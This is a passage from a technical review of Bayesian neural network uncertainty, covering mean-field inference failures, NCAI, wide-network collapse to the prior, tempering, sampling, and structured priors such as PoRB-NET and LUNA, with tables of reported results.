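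Mean-field inference doesn't get the full benefit of averaging, because it fits W and the z's together. It maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the expected log-likelihood of the data under q minus the divergence KL(q‖p) from the prior p. On the bimodal toy function, the sign of z determines whether the true network outputs the sine or the cosine, so the posterior for z given an observation is roughly half a Gaussian, cut off at zero. A full Gaussian fits this badly, so the true network gets a low ELBO. For four of five simulated datasets, the highest ELBO came from a fit that started at the posterior mode and put probability where there were no data.

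### Keeping the latent input random

In the bad solutions, the inferred z's depend on x or no longer look like draws from their prior. Yacoby and colleagues designed Noise-Constrained Approximate Inference (NCAI) to prevent both.

It first trains an ordinary neural network and copies its weights into the means of q, except for the weights attached to z. The means of the z's start at zero, so the model must at first explain the data through W. It then minimises

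−ELBO + λ₁ I(x; z) + λ₂ D[q(z)‖p(z)]

The first term penalises dependence between x and z, and the second penalises a mismatch between the distribution of all the inferred z's and their prior. Neither is practical to compute exactly, so NCAI penalises the correlation of the z means with x and y, and uses a statistical test of whether those means look Gaussian.

Yacoby and colleagues tested it on five synthetic and six real datasets. The table gives the test log-likelihood for six of the eleven.

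| Dataset | Ordinary BNN | BNN+LV, mean-field | BNN+LV, NCAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depeweg (heteroscedastic toy function) | −2.306 | −2.342 | −1.973 |
| Heavy Tail (synthetic) | −2.470 | −1.867 | −1.426 |
| Goldberg (synthetic) | −1.055 | −1.026 | −0.963 |
| Wine Quality | −1.143 | −1.709 | −0.849 |
| Lidar | −0.310 | 0.129 | 0.263 |
| Energy Efficiency | 1.281 | 0.573 | 0.898 |

NCAI had a higher average than mean-field inference on all eleven datasets, but on some, such as Abalone, the difference was well within the variation between data splits. On the Depeweg data, the mean-field BNN+LV did no better than an ordinary BNN, even though the function has the kind of noise that latent inputs are meant to represent.

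The ordinary BNN had the best log-likelihood only on Energy Efficiency. Its 95% intervals there covered about 80% of the outcomes, against about 94% for NCAI, so this is another case where a better log-likelihood did not come with better intervals.

It is less clear why NCAI works. On three of the five synthetic datasets, including Depeweg, the version without penalties did best on the validation data, so the whole gain came from the better starting point. On Lidar, the estimated dependence between x and z rose from 0.667 to 0.842 while the predictions improved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that independence explains the gains. The networks were also kept small to make the problem more likely to appear.

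With HMC as the reference, NCAI placed aleatoric uncertainty in the right regions, unlike mean-field inference. Both methods understated epistemic uncertainty where data were scarce. Yacoby and colleagues present NCAI as an extension of their theory and warn that it is not ready for safety-critical applications.

These experiments do not overturn the 2018 results, because Yacoby and colleagues tested only variational Bayes, whereas Depeweg and colleagues used α = 1, which gave a split close to HMC's. But the 2018 method also jointly fits independent Gaussians to the weights and latent inputs, so it may have the same problem to some degree. The comparison with HMC covered toy functions but not the industrial simulators, where an understated epistemic term would do the most harm.

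### Very wide networks ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that using a larger network to fix a poor fit can make mean-field inference worse. Their theorem covers networks of any depth with Gaussian noise of fixed variance. The activation function, which is the non-linear step in each hidden unit, must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning φ(−a) = −φ(a), as tanh is. For a fixed dataset, as the width M (the number of units per layer) goes to infinity, the predictions of the best possible mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior. The exact posterior's predictions instead converge to those of a Gaussian process fitted to the data.

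The proof has three steps.

1. A posterior close to the prior can't move the average prediction far. The KL divergence includes half the sum of the squared means of all the weights, which limits their total size. An odd unit whose incoming weights have mean zero has an average output of zero, so the average prediction moves only if the means shift in both the hidden and output layers. The network also divides its output by √M. Together these limit the shift to a constant times KL/√M for one hidden layer, and a similar bound holds for the variance.
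2. The KL divergence of the best q has a limit that does not depend on width. The prior is itself one of the candidates for q, so the best q must have an ELBO at least as high. Its KL divergence therefore can't exceed its gain in expected log-likelihood over the prior, and for a fixed dataset that gain is bounded.
3. The mean and variance of the predictions therefore approach those of the prior. With Gaussian noise, the expected log-likelihood depends only on these two quantities, so the gain from moving away from the prior shrinks to zero. The KL divergence must then also go to zero, and the whole predictive distribution returns to the prior.

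The bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the network's width. For one hidden layer, a typical input and a KL divergence of 10, the average prediction can differ from the prior's by at most about 0.94 at width 100 and 0.094 at width 10,000. The divergence may grow in proportion to the number of data points N, so for one hidden layer the guarantee requires M to grow faster than N². Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose to be useful at the usual widths.

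In practice, the effect appears at much smaller widths. With two training points, at −1 and +1, the average prediction of networks wider than about 1,000 units was within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean of zero. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also reports that mean-field networks with sigmoid units reverted to the prior at widths of 1,000 and 2,000. The 2018 toy problems used 20 units per layer, far below these widths.

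The theorem does not extend to the popular ReLU activation, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The average output of a ReLU unit is positive even under the prior and varies with x. Raising the mean of each of the M output weights by 1/√M therefore adds this full average to the prediction, but adds only M × (1/M) / 2 = 0.5 to the KL divergence at any width. If the data lie on the curve of this average against x, the best q will fit them better than the prior does. Coker and colleagues constructed such a dataset, and a very wide ReLU network fit it. On the two-point dataset, however, a very wide ReLU network still looked much like the prior, and across their other datasets the fit generally worsened with width.

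A common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a temperature T below 1, which gives the data more weight. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, asked how fast T must fall as the network widens. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer and schedules of the form T = τ/M^c, where M is the width. The mean prediction starts to respond to the data at c = 1/2, but the variance only does so at c = 1. By then the mean has overshot to the least-squares fit, which ignores the prior, so no schedule of this form recovers both. In their simulation, the exact posterior had a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25 at the test input. A schedule that gave the right mean left the variance at about 0.5, its prior value, and one that gave the right variance pushed the mean to about 2.05.

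### Sampling and newer approximations

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) relaxes the assumption of independent weights. It writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and fits distributions to those, so weights that share a factor vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes tens of thousands of parameters at rank 10, compared with two million for mean-field inference. Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, keeps the variational approach but replaces the ELBO with an objective based on the gradient of the log posterior. The new objective is meant to stop q from collapsing onto one peak, and the method scales to Vision Transformers, a type of large image model.

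The other way is to sample from the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 review gives the usual assessment that sampling is more faithful than variational inference but takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that the objection about computation is out of date. Recent methods train several networks in the ordinary way and start a sampling chain from each. The sampling then takes about as long as the training did, whereas earlier methods took 10 or 100 times as long.

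Sommer and Rügamer collect results for networks much larger than those in the DtAK Lab's experiments. On an image classifier with 11 million weights, sampling gave a log-likelihood of −0.26, compared with −0.30 for an ensemble. On one with 73 million weights, sampling had a calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.014 for a method that averages weights during training. Some of these results come from their own samplers. Prediction can still take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network, because every stored sample must process each new input.

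These comparisons rely on log-likelihood and calibration, so Yao and colleagues' objection applies to them. A better score may reflect a model and an inference error that happen to suit the test data. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks and call for better ways to check it. For a network of about 500 weights, like those in the 2018 toy problems, the user can still run HMC and compare the two kinds of uncertainty directly.

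## Whether the prior expresses the uncertainty a user intends

Comparing a faster method with HMC can show whether it has found the right posterior, but even the exact posterior may not express what the user believes. Bayes' rule only reweights the functions the prior allows, so it cannot recover one the prior excludes, however well that function fits the data. Far from the data, plausible networks can make different predictions and still fit the data about equally well, so the spread of their predictions there comes mostly from the prior.

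Users often know something about the function they want to learn, such as how quickly its output can change or which values are impossible. But it is hard to see what the usual independent Gaussian priors on a network's weights imply about the function. A Gaussian process is easier to set up. Its lengthscale controls how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs can differ much, and its amplitude controls how far the function tends to stray from its average. Gillis and Trappenberg write that the BNN prior "remains under-examined".

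### Hidden units that cluster around zero

In *Towards Expressive Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Coker, Pradier and Doshi-Velez (2019) traced one problem to the location of the hidden units. With a single input x, a hidden unit computes φ(wx + b), which equals φ(w(x − c)) with c = −b/w. If φ is bump-shaped, c is the centre of the bump. When w and b are independent Gaussians with mean zero, c has a Cauchy distribution, which peaks at zero and has very long tails. If their variances are also equal, half of all centres lie between −1 and 1. A network with 100 hidden units then has on average 25 centres between 0 and 1, but only 0.29 between 10 and 11.

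The prior therefore gives an input of zero a special role, although the position of zero often depends only on the choice of units. Switching from Celsius to kelvin would move room-temperature data from about 20 to about 293, where there are almost no hidden units. With bump-shaped units, the prior uncertainty also shrinks far from zero, so the model's predictions are more certain there even without any data. Rescaling the inputs so that their average is zero helps, but the prior still allows less variation at the edges of the data than in the middle.

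Their alternative is the Poisson process radial basis function network (PoRB-NET), which adds up bumps of different heights:

f(x) = b + Σ_k w_k exp(−s_k² (x − c_k)² / 2)

Here w_k is the height of bump k, c_k is its centre, and a larger s_k makes the bump narrower. A Poisson process places the centres at random along the input. If its intensity λ is constant, any stretch of length L contains λL centres on average. The number of hidden units is therefore also random, and the sampler adds and removes units as it runs.

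A user who wants a function that changes more quickly can raise λ to get more bumps. But if their width stays the same, more of them overlap at every input, and the amplitude rises too. If σ_b² and σ_w² are the prior variances of b and the heights, and every bump has the same s, the variance of f(x) is about σ_b² + σ_w² √π λ/s. Coker and colleagues cancel the unwanted effect by setting s = s₀λ, where s₀ is a constant. Doubling λ then gives twice as many bumps, each half as wide, so the same number overlap at any input. The covariance becomes

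Cov(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≈ σ_b² + σ_w² (√π / s₀) exp(−s₀² λ² (x₁ − x₂)² / 4)

λ now appears only in the exponent, so it controls the smoothness, while σ_w controls the amplitude. The covariance is that of a standard Gaussian process, but it does not require an infinitely wide network. The centres only need to cover a region that extends well beyond the data. For a function that is smooth in some places and changes quickly in others, λ can vary with the input, and the model learns it from the data. The amplitude is then only roughly constant, which they checked numerically.

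They also proved that, with constant λ, the predicted function converges to the true one as the number of observations goes to infinity. Models with no upper limit on their number of parameters don't always converge this way. The proof requires the prior to give very little probability to extremely large parameter values and enough to models close to the truth. The theorem does not guarantee that the uncertainty is right for a small dataset.

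The lab ran HMC for both PoRB-NET and an ordinary BNN, so differences in their results should come from the prior. The lab matched the two priors by the expected number of times a function crosses zero going upward.

| Time series | Log-likelihood, BNN | Log-likelihood, PoRB-NET | Error, BNN | Error, PoRB-NET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | −0.58 ± 0.26 | −0.03 ± 0.14 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.02 |
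| Volatility index | 0.55 ± 0.67 | 0.15 ± 1.02 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| MIMIC (hospital data) | −0.52 ± 0.29 | 0.04 ± 0.33 | 0.14 ± 0.06 | 0.18 ± 0.06 |

PoRB-NET did better on both measures only on the motorcycle series. Coker and colleagues write that it also had a lower error on the hospital data, but their table shows a higher error, though the difference is within the variation. The plots are better evidence for their argument, since the ordinary BNN's predictions fluctuate widely on both the motorcycle and hospital series. PoRB-NET has only one hidden layer, and the researchers left faster inference to future work.

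### Features that cannot vary in the gaps

A neural linear model makes inference easy by using a network with fixed learned features, φ(x), and a Bayesian linear regression as its last layer. Only the last layer's weights have a distribution, so the posterior has an exact formula. The epistemic variance at x is

φ(x)ᵀ V φ(x), where V⁻¹ = I/α + ΦᵀΦ/σ²

Here Φ contains the features of all the training points, α is the prior variance of each weight, and σ² is the noise variance.

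The model can only represent weighted sums of its features, so the features in effect become part of the prior. In *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary training often produces features that leave the model confident in gaps between the data.

Suppose there are 50 observations at x = −1 and 50 at x = 1, with α = σ² = 1. If the only features are a constant and x, the epistemic variance is about 0.02 at the data and 0.01 at x = 0, so it is lowest in the middle of the gap. Adding a feature that equals 1 at x = 0 and 0 at both −1 and 1 raises the variance at x = 0 to 1.01, because the data provide no information about that feature's weight. The variance at the data stays the same.

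None of the three usual ways to train the features rewards the network for learning this extra one.

- Maximum likelihood rewards only the fit to the training data. The extra feature is zero at every training point, so the fit doesn't change. Whether the network learns such a feature depends on its random starting weights, and in the experiments it rarely did.
- Maximum a posteriori training adds a penalty on large weights. Building the extra feature takes larger weights, so the penalty discourages it.
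- Marginal likelihood averages the fit over all possible last-layer weights. This average also depends only on the features at the training points, and in practice training usually includes the same penalty.

Thakur and colleagues also claim that without the penalty, marginal-likelihood training makes the features of a ReLU network grow without limit. This appears to be wrong, because with fixed noise, very large features spread the prior predictive distribution so thinly that the observed outputs become less likely. The formula in their appendix has the wrong sign on the term that measures this spread. Their main argument does not depend on the claim.

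Log-likelihood on held-out data from the same range as the training data can't show which features are better either, because it doesn't measure uncertainty where there are no data. In one of their examples, the overconfident model scored slightly higher.

Their remedy, UNA (uncertainty-aware) training, has two steps. It first trains several auxiliary linear regressors at once on the same features, with an objective that makes the regressors behave as the user wants. It then discards them, keeps the features and fits the usual Bayesian linear regression. LUNA, the version they tested, looks for regressors that fit the data but extrapolate differently. It maximises

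average log-likelihood − weight penalty − κ Σ_{i<j} cos²(∇f_i, ∇f_j)

where ∇f_i is the gradient of regressor i, the direction in which its prediction rises fastest, and κ sets the importance of diversity. The squared cosine is 1 for the gradients (1, 0) and (2, 0), which are parallel, and 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Since all the regressors must still fit the training data, they can differ most easily where there are none. To choose settings, LUNA keeps the models in the top 10% for log-likelihood on validation data and picks the most diverse of them.

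The main test used six datasets with artificial gaps in one variable. The table gives the percentage by which average epistemic uncertainty was higher inside the gap than outside it.

| Dataset and variable | LUNA | Ordinary neural linear model | Ordinary ensemble | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, Froude number | 59 ± 37 | 24 ± 17 | 27 ± 12 | 72 ± 20 |
| Concrete, cement | 56 ± 29 | −6 ± 4 | 121 ± 27 | 76 ± 15 |
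| Concrete, superplasticizer | 416 ± 198 | 5 ± 6 | 163 ± 27 | 119 ± 20 |
| Boston, rooms | −11 ± 5 | −7 ± 4 | −6 ± 11 | −16 ± 7 |
| Boston, lower-status population | 29 ± 18 | −6 ± 8 | 19 ± 11 | −2 ± 9 |
| Boston, pupil–teacher ratio | 61 ± 45 | −4 ± 6 | 40 ± 16 | 18 ± 13 |

LUNA was more uncertain in the gap by at least one standard deviation on five of the six datasets, while the ordinary neural linear model was on only one. This supports the diagnosis, but an ordinary ensemble also met that threshold on five datasets, with less variation on most of them. The measure also doesn't show whether the uncertainty was the right size. On the superplasticizer data, where LUNA's increase was largest, its error in the gap was 10.1, compared with 8.5 for the ordinary neural linear model, and the two had almost the same log-likelihood in the gap.

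In a transfer test on a synthetic function with one input, Thakur and colleagues trained the features on data outside a gap, froze them and refitted only the last layer to data from inside the gap. LUNA's features worked better than those of the two other methods, regardless of the number of features. In another test, they trained a network to estimate age from photographs of men. Its epistemic uncertainty was 168% higher for women's faces than for the training photographs, but only 14% higher for new photographs of men.

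LUNA had no clear advantage in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model's uncertainty to choose where to evaluate a function next. On three of four benchmarks, it finished about as far from the optimum as most other methods. On the fourth, a function with six inputs, it finished 0.32 from the optimum, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary neural linear model and 0.01 for a Gaussian process.

### Turning a rule into a prior

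Some knowledge takes the form of a rule about outputs. A doctor may know that patients with certain readings need treatment, even if the records contain few such patients. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, developed a prior for rules of this kind. The user specifies a region of inputs and the outputs that are either allowed or forbidden there. The prior is then

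p_C(W) = p(W) × Π_t g(f(x_t; W) | x_t)

where p(W) is the usual Gaussian prior, the x_t are inputs sampled from the region, and g is high when the network's output obeys the rule. For allowed values in regression, g can be a mixture of Gaussians centred on those values. For forbidden values, it can be a function that falls steeply when the output enters the forbidden range. Any standard inference method can use the new prior.

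Each sampled input acts much like an extra observation whose label comes from the rule, so sampling more inputs makes the rule stronger, even if the user is no more sure of it.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on about 405,000 training examples from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The task was to predict whether a patient with low blood pressure should receive fluids or drugs that raise it. One rule required treatment for patients with high creatinine, high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output, and another required it for patients with high lactate and low bicarbonate. They sampled 5,000 points from the regions where the rules apply. The ordinary BNN broke a rule at 78.3% of the points and the constrained one at 13.6%. With the constraints, test accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.706, while the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.222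 to 0.290.

A violation rate of 13.6% is too high for a rule that protects patients. Discarding every sampled network that breaks a rule can eliminate the remaining violations, if enough networks are left. In a toy problem, this step discarded all 100 of the ordinary BNN's networks but only 4% of the constrained ones.

The prior is most useful where data are scarce, but the data there also can't correct a bad constraint, which would make the model confident in wrong predictions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an expert could specify a constraint wrongly or even maliciously, and suggest making constraints public so that others can review them.

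### Should a network behave like a Gaussian process?

As the width of a BNN with Gaussian priors goes to infinity, the network becomes a Gaussian process. The user can then do exact inference for regression and avoid the failure of mean-field inference in very wide networks. This raises the question of why anyone would use a finite BNN.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Advantages of Finite- v.s. Infinite-Width...*, Yao, Yacoby and colleagues (2022) compared finite- and infinite-width Bayesian neural networks on functions drawn from known Gaussian processes. They used finite networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 200 units and sampled the posteriors with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). When the infinite network's assumptions did not match the process that generated the data, finite networks often predicted better. Their advantage increased with the size of the mismatch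 and decreased with network width.

The likely reason is that a finite network has a more flexible prior. When the hidden weights are fixed, the output is Gaussian, with a variance that depends on those weights. In a small network this variance differs a lot between draws of the weights, so averaging over the draws gives a heavy-tailed distribution. In an infinite network these differences average out. When Yao and colleagues split sampled functions into cosine waves of different frequencies, the finite networks gave more probability to waves with large amplitudes, as did the process that generated the data.

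They then removed the high-frequency waves from the finite networks' prior, and the predictions got worse. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it. Predictions hardly changed until they had removed more than 91% of the frequencies, and losing that many would probably hurt any model. The main experiments also used functions of a single input.

These results complicate the case for PoRB-NET, which is designed to give a BNN the simple controls of a Gaussian process. The controls help a user who knows the right smoothness and amplitude, but a user who guesses wrong may do better with a prior that the data can more easily override. PoRB-NET can partly address this by learning λ from the data.

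Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, based their priors on the weights of networks trained in the ordinary way. In fully connected networks, extreme weights were more common than under a Gaussian distribution. In convolutional networks, which process images through small filters, neighbouring weights within a filter were correlated. They built these patterns into priors and sampled the posteriors for image classifiers. Heavy-tailed priors improved the accuracy and log-likelihood of fully connected networks in nearly all cases, and correlated priors improved the classification performance of ResNets, a type of deep convolutional network.

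Heavy-tailed priors had mixed effects on uncertainty. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they made calibration worse and left the detection of unfamiliar images about the same. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, they improved calibration but made detection worse. A prior that improves predictions therefore doesn't necessarily improve the uncertainty estimates that active learning and the risk penalty depend on.

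Fortuin and colleagues also examined the cold posterior effect, in which a BNN predicts better after its posterior is sharpened. This shouldn't happen if the prior, the noise model and the inference are all correct. Heavy-tailed priors removed the effect in fully connected networks, which suggests the Gaussian prior caused it there. In ResNets, the correlated priors slightly increased the effect, so something other than the prior may be the cause there.

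*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts the prior on the distribution that produces the data instead of on the network's weights. It defines the best weights as those that minimise the average loss under that distribution, so uncertainty about the distribution becomes uncertainty about the network. The user still has to make assumptions, but about data, by choosing a base distribution that affects how much variance remains where data are sparse.

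The DtAK Lab seems to have stopped working on BNN priors. A bibliography of Doshi-Velez's papers from 2007 to 2025 lists none on the subject after 2022. The closest entries from 2025 are two papers that connect Bayesian methods to federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data. In 2026, Zhang, Verma and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, published *Prompting the Unknown*, on how the wording of a prompt relates to the uncertainty of a language model's response.
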